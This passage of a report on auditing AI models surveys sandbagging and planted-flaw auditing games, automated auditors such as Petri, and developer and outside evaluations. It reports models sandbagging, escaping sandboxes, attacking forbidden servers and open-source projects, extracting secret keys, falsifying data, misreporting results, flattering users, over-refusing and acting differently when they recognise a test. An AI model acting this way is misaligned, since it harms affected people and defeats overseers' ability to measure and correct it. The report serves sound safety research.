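In the second phase, the team trained models on a single correct solution that a stronger model had written for a test problem. This fully restored Cedar's performance, and the team changed its verdict. The team ran out of time to train Yew, or to train Oak on the set of computer-security challenges, the one test where Oak was sandbagging. When the researchers trained Oak on that test after the game, its score rose by about 35 points.

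But the password raised Oak's score on that test by only 13 points, so most of the gain from training did not come from recovering what the red team had hidden. Benign models also improved. Baobab gained 10 points on a set of difficult science questions, which kept the team suspicious of it. Most models became almost perfect at noughts and crosses, because the computer opponent always replied the same way and a model could copy the game it had trained on.

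False positives matter more when sandbagging is rare. Suppose 5 models in 100 are sandbagging, and a test flags all 5 of them and 20% of the 95 benign ones. Then 19 of the 24 flagged models are benign.

Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that developers train models on a task before measuring their ability at it, whether or not they suspect sandbagging. This makes sense for choosing safeguards, because a developer needs to know what the model can do more than why it scored low earlier. Developers would still need detection to find out whether models are concealing their abilities and whether the training has worked.

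The method requires correct solutions to train on, which may not exist for open-ended research. Developers also can't rely on training with easier tasks instead. Training Cedar on one test usually restored its performance on others, but this didn't work for Oak, which was sandbagging on only one kind of task. A more capable model might also perform well whenever it recognised it was in training and keep sandbagging elsewhere.

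### How much a hint helps

In the sandbagging game, the blue team knew what kind of flaw to look for. *Who's the Evil Twin?* (Balappanawar, Vattikuti and colleagues, 2025) varied how much the blue team knew. The red team trained two similar models, one of which had an undesirable behaviour, and the blue team had to identify that model, with a 50% chance of being right by guessing.

In the first of six rounds, the models were image classifiers. The flawed ones labelled any picture with a small red triangle in the corner as a truck, but were almost exactly as accurate as their twins on normal pictures. The blue team altered test images slightly, in the direction that most increased a classifier's error, and compared the twins' performance. This identified the flawed model 82 per cent of the time. The red team then gave a hint that trucks made up 28 per cent of the flawed model's training data,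 compared with 10 per cent of its twin's. When the blue team looked only at trucks, it was right every time. Adding random noise to the images identified the flawed model only 58 per cent of the time.

The blue team identified the models perfectly but still didn't learn what was wrong, since the method never recovered the red triangle. The team also got a perfect score in the second round, this time without a hint, but that test was easier. The planted difference was that only one twin had been trained to resist altered images, and the method measures that resistance.

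The other four rounds used language models. In one, the flawed model had hidden instructions that contained invented private information about the user, and the blue team extracted all of them without a hint. The flaws in the remaining rounds came from training, and hints mattered much more:

- One model claimed that incurable diseases could be cured. The hint was to ask for a story about someone with cancer, and the flawed model was more likely to write a happy ending.
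- Another promoted a brand of detergent. Given prompts on a related subject, it made up companies with names based on the brand.
- A third had lost its knowledge of Harry Potter. After a strong hint, the auditors compared how predictable each model found various book titles, which exposed the gap.

Without hints, standard benchmarks gave weak signals in the first two cases and none in the third. The medical round also had an accidental giveaway, because only one twin contained extra layers from its training.

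An auditor who already knows to ask for a story about cancer can skip most of the search. Balappanawar and colleagues defend hints as realistic because users or auditors may notice small signs of misbehaviour before anyone understands the cause. This argument fits an investigation prompted by a complaint better than a routine check before release. The blue team also had an almost identical harmless model for comparison, which many auditors would not have.

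### An investigator that can repeat the audit

Human teams are too slow and expensive to compare many methods this way. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) used a language model as the auditor and gave it 56 models to investigate. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B with one of 14 behaviours. Some behaviours, such as flattery, appear in most conversations, while others, such as a secret loyalty to a country, appear only in certain contexts.

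The researchers planted each of the 14 behaviours in two ways, by training on example conversations that showed it or on documents that described it. They then used two versions of further training to make the models less likely to confess, which gives 14 × 2 × 2 = 56 models. Sheshadri and colleagues report that before this further training, models trained on documents confessed on about 51 per cent of test prompts and models trained on conversations on about 9 per cent. After the stronger version, the rates were about 2 and 1 per cent respectively.

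The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, can set a model's instructions and hold a conversation with it over many turns. It keeps a research log and a list of suspected behaviours, and chooses its next questions based on what it has found. After writing about 25,000 tokens, it narrows the list to ten guesses, and another model checks whether any of them matches the planted behaviour. Sheshadri and colleagues ran 16 audits of each model with each of 13 sets of tools, more than 11,000 in all. The table gives average success rates for some of the tool sets.

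| Tool added to ordinary conversation | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Helper writes passages for the model to continue | 58.0% |
| Helper gets the model to write the user's messages | 53.2% |
| Helper writes the first words of the model's answers | 51.6% |
| Reports from Petri, another automated auditor | 30.9% |
| Shifting the model's internal states towards honesty | 22.3% |

In the three most successful tools, another language model writes many varied prompts and returns all the replies. When the investigator had to write the prompts for the same three techniques itself, it did no better than with conversation alone. It often used a tool only five to ten times before going back to ordinary chat.

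One planted behaviour shows why variety matters. The model is enthusiastic about everything when the user works at Anthropic, and behaves normally with everyone else. An auditor who never mentions Anthropic won't see anything unusual. But when the helper got the model to write messages as if it were the user, some began by identifying the writer as an Anthropic researcher. The investigator sent these messages back to the model, saw the change in tone and identified the behaviour.

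Petri's average is low, but its results vary by behaviour. Its standard scenarios mostly concern sabotage, which few of the planted behaviours involve. With Petri's reports, the investigator identified a tendency to defer to users in 41 of 64 audits, compared with 17 using conversation alone. For a behaviour related to animal welfare, however, the investigator's successes fell from 60 to 37.

Several tools produced good evidence when the researchers tested them separately but didn't help the investigator. It used them too little, followed false leads, and sometimes saw the planted behaviour without recognising its importance. Haiku is a small model, so a more capable investigator might benefit more from the same tools.

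These success rates don't measure false alarms. All 56 models have a planted behaviour, and an audit counts as a success even if nine of the ten guesses are wrong. A developer given such a report on a new model would have to investigate ten suspicions without knowing whether any was correct. The researchers also developed their tools on 12 of the 56 models, which may inflate the averages slightly.

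### Whether planted flaws resemble natural ones

A planted flaw may be easier or harder to find than one that arises in ordinary training. If so, a blue team's success rate is weak evidence of how it would do in a real audit, where no one knows the answer.

Marks and colleagues acknowledge that their game was easier than a realistic audit in some ways and harder in others. It was easier because the training data included an explicit explanation of the model's behaviour, and because the made-up documents appeared next to one another. A natural objective would probably come from many scattered influences that no single document explains. The game was harder because they had trained the model to keep its objective secret, which might not happen naturally.

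Taylor and colleagues expect that their sandbagging models were in one respect harder to detect than real ones. The red team had trained them directly to underperform, so they didn't need to reason about when and how to do it. A real sandbagging model might have to work this out in its written reasoning, where a monitor could catch it. But further training may remove a planted habit more easily than it would change a model that underperforms in pursuit of a goal. The planted models may also have had no concept of themselves as sandbagging, so a deception probe would have less to detect. In a commentary on the game, Taylor and Bloom say that nobody knows in detail what real sandbagging will look like, and suggest reading such games as evidence about which methods work.

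AuditBench shows that even this more modest reading needs care. The best tool succeeded in 87 and 83 per cent of audits on the two groups of models built from documents. The tool's average across all four equal-sized groups was 58 per cent, so it must have averaged only about 31 per cent on the two groups built from conversations. Every group had the same 14 behaviours, so the method of planting them made a difference of about 54 points, while the best tool raised the overall average by about 22.

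A tool's usefulness also depended on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Tools that examine a model's internal states helped with the models that were easiest to audit, but often made the investigator do worse on the hardest ones. Sheshadri and colleagues varied the training so that a tool couldn't look good merely because it suited one kind of planted flaw. A tool that works on all four groups is a safer choice than one that works on a single group, although the flaws in all four were planted.

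The objection is weaker when the concern is sabotage by people. A developer who wanted to fool evaluators could directly train a model to underperform, and Taylor and colleagues consider their game representative of that case.

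## Interactive audits of frontier models

Developers audit their most capable models before release without knowing what, if anything, is wrong with them. Other people can check the transcript if an audit finds bad behaviour, but if it finds nothing, there is no red team that can reveal what the auditors missed.

### How an automated audit runs

A model can misbehave in far more ways than researchers have time to test by hand. Anthropic therefore built language models that do the testing, and in October 2025 it released one such tool, Petri, for anyone to use. In its first run, on 14 leading models, Petri found deception and other problems, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches Petri, an open-source tool for automated AI model safety audits*. Mitchell (2026) reported in *Anthropic hands Petri AI test tool to Meridian Labs* that Anthropic has used Petri on every Claude model since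 Sonnet 4.5 and gave it to an independent non-profit in May 2026. The latest version, Petri 3.0, lets researchers adjust the auditor model separately from the model being audited.

Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists the main parts of the tool. Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a model hides its own mistakes. An audit might then run as follows:

1. The researcher writes a seed instruction, such as "Find out whether an AI bookkeeper conceals an error from its manager".
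2. The auditor invents the situation. It tells the target that it keeps the accounts of a small firm, and gives it simulated tools for reading invoices and making payments.
3. The auditor plays both the manager and the software over many turns. When the target pays an invoice, the auditor makes up a reply from the bank showing that the firm has now paid twice. The manager then asks whether the payments went smoothly.
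4. If the target admits the error, the auditor can roll the conversation back and try again, this time with a manager who has threatened to replace the bookkeeper.
5. A judge model scores the transcript against a fixed rubric, for instance on whether the target deceived the user.
6. Researchers read the transcripts with worrying scores and decide whether the target really misbehaved.

*Automated Behavioral Audit* summarises the method Anthropic used on Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. An investigator model held 2,300 sessions on about 1,150 handwritten scenarios, and a judge scored the sessions on roughly 30 kinds of behaviour. That is only two sessions per scenario, though the investigator could restart the conversation within a session. The investigator could also write part of the target's replies, so some transcripts may show what auditors can push a model into, not what it would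 do unprompted.

Human review can fail as well. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) describes testing Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026. An automatic grader marked some runs as cheating. After skimming those runs, peralice thought the grader was wrong, but a closer look showed that the model had misreported the numbers in its own code.

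### Two developers test each other's models

In June and early July 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI each ran their own alignment tests on the other's public models. Both published their results that August, and OpenAI (2025) described the exercise as the first of its kind.

VentureBeat reported that OpenAI and Anthropic both found reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini and Anthropic's Claude 4, resistant to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), while GPT-4.1 was easier to misuse. Briefly's *Anthropic and OpenAI publish joint alignment tests*, however, describes o4-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 as more willing than o3 to help with abuse, including biological weapons. Both accounts may be right, because a model can resist jailbreaks and still cooperate with other harmful requests.

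According to the same summary, none of the models seemed seriously misaligned. The Claude models were more cautious but regularly flattered users and sometimes confirmed their delusions. Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 refused to answer up to 70 per cent of questions they were uncertain about. This caution would improve their scores on a test that counts only wrong answers and lower them on one that counts only unanswered questions. The companies had relaxed some safety filters for each other, so the results apply more to the models than to the products people use.

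### What developers find in their own models

The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares OpenAI's flagship model of September 2026 with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The table gives the percentage of runs in which each model misbehaved.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Retries or bypasses an action that a monitor has blocked | 5 | 0 |
| Works around a warning or access restriction | 64 | 19 |
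| Attacks a forbidden server during a hacking exercise | 55.4 | 0 |
| Follows improper instructions on a message board | 52 | 0 |
| Causes harm in simulated office software | 18.8 | 3.4 |
| Gets a serious flag on a replayed coding task | 0.135 | 0.063 |

The forbidden server is a honeypot, a temptation that the testers plant. The model works on a hacking exercise so hard that it nearly always fails, but it can get the answer by breaking into part of the system that runs the test. Astra left the server alone and solved the exercise legitimately in 1.3 per cent of runs. OpenAI built this test after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026 while working on similar exercises.

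For the last row, OpenAI took 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff, kept each conversation up to the final turn, and had both models write that turn. Another model simulated the software's responses. A monitor looked for serious misbehaviour, such as deleting stored data without asking, and flagged Astra 34 times and Sol 73 times. In one flagged case, a user asked Astra to investigate duplicate notifications, and Astra extracted a service's secret key and used it to read messages. Astra had fewer flags than Sol overall, but more for searching for credentials.

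OpenAI chose difficult situations and usually turned off other safeguards, so most of these percentages don't estimate how often the models misbehave in ordinary use. The comparison between models can also favour the newer one, as OpenAI acknowledges for a separate set of jailbreak prompts that attackers wrote to defeat earlier models. A honeypot inspired by earlier models' misconduct may have a milder form of the same bias.

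Anthropic's results also improved sharply. The company tested its models in more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain the model. A model could complete most of the scenarios only by escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21 per cent, Opus 5.5 in 3.3 per cent and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1 per cent.

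Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 puts the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment at "low". The company had previously said "very low", and it cited recent incidents in cybersecurity evaluations when it changed the rating. In July, it had reported in Claude Opus 5's system card that the model was its most aligned so far on the automated audit. Events outside the audit therefore made the company less confident despite good audit scores.

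Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude ran commands on a server through a software flaw, submitted a sensitive form on a real website and worked around restrictions on data. Some of the websites involved belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact.

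### What outside evaluators find

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested Astra on simulated hacking exercises in which earlier attempts had failed and someone seemed to have left internet access on by accident. It used an internal version of Petri, with other models simulating everything that Astra's tools returned. In some runs, Astra attacked unrelated open-source software projects, writing malicious code and inventing identities to get developers to accept the code.

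Astra did this in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. OpenAI's honeypot had found no attacks by the same model, but it offered Astra a couple of planted servers, whereas the institute's simulation offered the whole internet. OpenAI warns that finding no attacks in its honeypot is weak evidence about other situations, and the institute's result supports that warning. The institute also looked for unprompted sabotage of AI safety research and found none.

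Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days to test a near-final version of Astra. In a simulated research task about the welfare of AI models, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, while Sol did so in 36 of 100. Apollo still concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment, because the testing was short and Astra often recognised that it was being tested.

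METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, tested an early version of Mythos 5.2. Its conclusions, quoted in thezvi's *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, are mostly about the model's abilities. METR found the model a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, but thought it was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research at Anthropic. These findings help show how much damage a hidden flaw could do, but they don't show whether the model has one.

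Outside evaluators don't report to the developer's management, but they depend on the developer for access. The version of Mythos 5.2 that METR tested was better at AI research than the one Anthropic released. Apollo could read Sol's answers but not its reasoning, so it had to compare Astra's awareness of being tested with an older model's.

### When the model recognises the test

Evaluation awareness can make an audit less valid because a model that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Auditors can look for signs of recognition in the model's written reasoning or internal states. The table gives recent rates of evaluation awareness.

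| Model | Measure | Rate | Earlier model |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning, replayed coding tasks | 9.6% | 2.8% (GPT-5.6 Sol) |
| GPT-6 Astra | Written reasoning, Apollo's tests | 41.1% | 27.7% (GPT-5.5) |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | Internal states, automated audit | 43% | 36% (Claude Opus 5.5) |

These rates aren't comparable across rows, because the tests and measures differ. A single model's rate also depends on the setting. When Apollo let Astra reason for longer, its rate rose from 41.1 to 50.6 per cent.

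cheema (2026) explains the Claude figure in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*. An investigator model examines the target's internal states with interpretability tools, and a judge gives each transcript a score from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more means that awareness of a test appears to have shaped a concrete choice. The 43 per cent is the share of transcripts at or above that level.

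As cheema points out, this doesn't show whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much. It is harmless for a model to recognise a test if it behaves the same way regardless. Auditors therefore need to change what the model believes about being tested and measure how its behaviour changes.

peralice did this by adding a line to a honeypot task saying that it was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour. Fable 5.2's rate of cheating dropped from 34 to 7 per cent, while Fable 5.1's only dropped from 57 to 53 per cent. An auditor who saw only the labelled runs would have underestimated Fable 5.2's cheating by a factor of almost five. Its rate in real use may be even higher than 34 per cent, since the model could have recognised some of the unlabelled runs as tests. But peralice used only one task, chosen because it had been revealing in earlier tests, and describes the work as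 very tentative.

Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 share an underlying model, so the result also casts doubt on Mythos 5.2's low rate of sandbox escapes. But awareness doesn't explain the whole improvement. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.1 had almost the same awareness scores on the automated audit, 36 and 35 per cent, yet Opus 5.5 escaped the sandbox about one sixth as often. Something else must have changed as well, unless awareness followed a very different pattern in the sandbox tests.

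Awareness can also make a model look worse than it is. Astra often considered whether the hacking exercises were simulated, and sometimes correctly spotted mistakes in the simulation. If it attacks only targets it knows are fake, the 60 attacks are much weaker evidence of what it would do on a real network. However, UK AISI notes that in earlier security incidents, other companies' models wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds. A model that is careless whenever it suspects a simulation is dangerous if it can mistake a real environment for a simulated one.

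### Making a test harder to recognise

Auditors can try to remove the clues that a scenario is a test. Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added measures to make the tool's scenarios more realistic, along with 70 new scenarios. Realism is hard to achieve because the auditor has to invent emails, files and error messages that a target of similar or greater ability won't recognise as fake.

Replaying real work avoids some of this invention. To check its replayed coding tasks, OpenAI gave a judge model, GPT-5.6 Sol, pairs of transcripts, one original and one replayed with Astra, and asked which was real. Sol picked the replay 42.6 per cent of the time, near the 50 per cent expected from guessing. However, Astra may detect clues that Sol misses.

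When OpenAI also excluded every task on which either model's reasoning mentioned a test, Astra still received about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than Sol. This makes it less likely that awareness of being tested explains the improvement, but the method misses any suspicion that a model doesn't write down. Astra controls its written reasoning better than Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. As Transformer reported, OpenAI wrote that if the model tried to sandbag covertly, "we would likely be unable to catch it".

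### Training on the audit

Training a model to remove a flaw can spoil the test that found it. Suppose the bookkeeper audit catches a model hiding double payments, and the developer trains the model on those transcripts until it always confesses. The model will then pass a repeat of the audit whether it has become more honest or has only learned to confess when a ledger shows a double payment. If the developer uses the judge's scores as the reward, the model may also learn to exploit the judge's flaws.

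The developer can cause a milder form of the problem without training on any transcript. If it trains ten versions of a model and releases the one with the best audit score, it selects partly for flaws the audit misses. A public tool such as Petri adds another risk, because its scenarios and transcripts can end up in later models' training data. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview treats contamination and "Goodharting" as risks of the company's training process. "Goodharting" refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people aim for it.

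Developers respond by holding some tests back. OpenAI built the tests with blocked actions and with warnings after Astra had finished training, so Astra can't have learned those scenarios. Astra passed every run of the blocked-action tests and failed 19 per cent of runs with warnings. For its jailbreak tests, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker model that it had never used to generate training data. The honeypot test is less strictly separated from training. OpenAI penalised Astra for cheating on other tasks, though it didn't train Astra on honeypots designed to resemble this one, and the test measures whether the effect of that training carries over.

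A held-out test is no longer independent of training once a developer uses its results to train a model. If OpenAI now trains the next model to respect warnings, it will need new situations to find out whether the training worked. The people who write those situations may share assumptions with the people who designed the training. Outside evaluators can help by keeping their scenarios private, as long as the developer doesn't receive enough detail to train on them.

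Evaluation awareness weakens even an unused test, because a model can recognise a honeypot by its general form without having seen that particular one. OpenAI suggests that if a model reasons about how it will be graded during a test, the test should be treated much like one it saw in training.

### What a clean audit supports

If a model passes *n* independent runs of a test without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its true failure rate on that test is below 3/*n*. Apollo ran Astra 20,000 times with a prompt explaining how inaccurate labels would harm the welfare of AI models, and Astra never falsified a label. That puts the rate below 0.015 per cent. Without the explanation, the rate was 0.17 per cent, more than ten times that limit. The limit therefore applies only to the prompt tested, and a slightly different prompt could produce a higher rate.

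A clean audit is evidence against unknown flaws only to the extent that the audit was likely to find them. Suppose 10 models in 100 have a certain flaw, and the audit never raises a false alarm. If it catches 9 of the 10, 91 models pass and one of them is flawed, about 1 per cent. If it catches only 2, 98 pass and 8 of them are flawed, about 8 per cent. The clean report looks the same in both cases. Tests with planted flaws, as in AuditBench, give some idea of the catch rate, but the rate for natural flaws is unknown.

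Audits should be more likely to catch a flaw that shows up in most situations than one with a rare trigger. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) therefore makes separate claims about "pervasive" and "context-dependent" misalignment. It argues that severe pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone unnoticed, but claims only that the expected harm from the context-dependent kind is low. Besides the audit, the case against hidden pervasive misalignment draws on experience with earlier models, experiments with training processes designed to produce misalignment, and a review of how Anthropic trained the models. One limitation Anthropic lists is that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes.

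For Mythos 5.2, Anthropic updated this argument instead of writing a new one. According to thezvi, the company acknowledged that the model's greater abilities weaken the part of the argument that relies on the alignment assessment, but considered the conclusion secure because the other parts also support it. thezvi mostly agrees, but worries that judging each model by its difference from the last could keep an argument in use after it stops being credible. Small changes that are each acceptable could add up to a model that the original evidence no longer covers.
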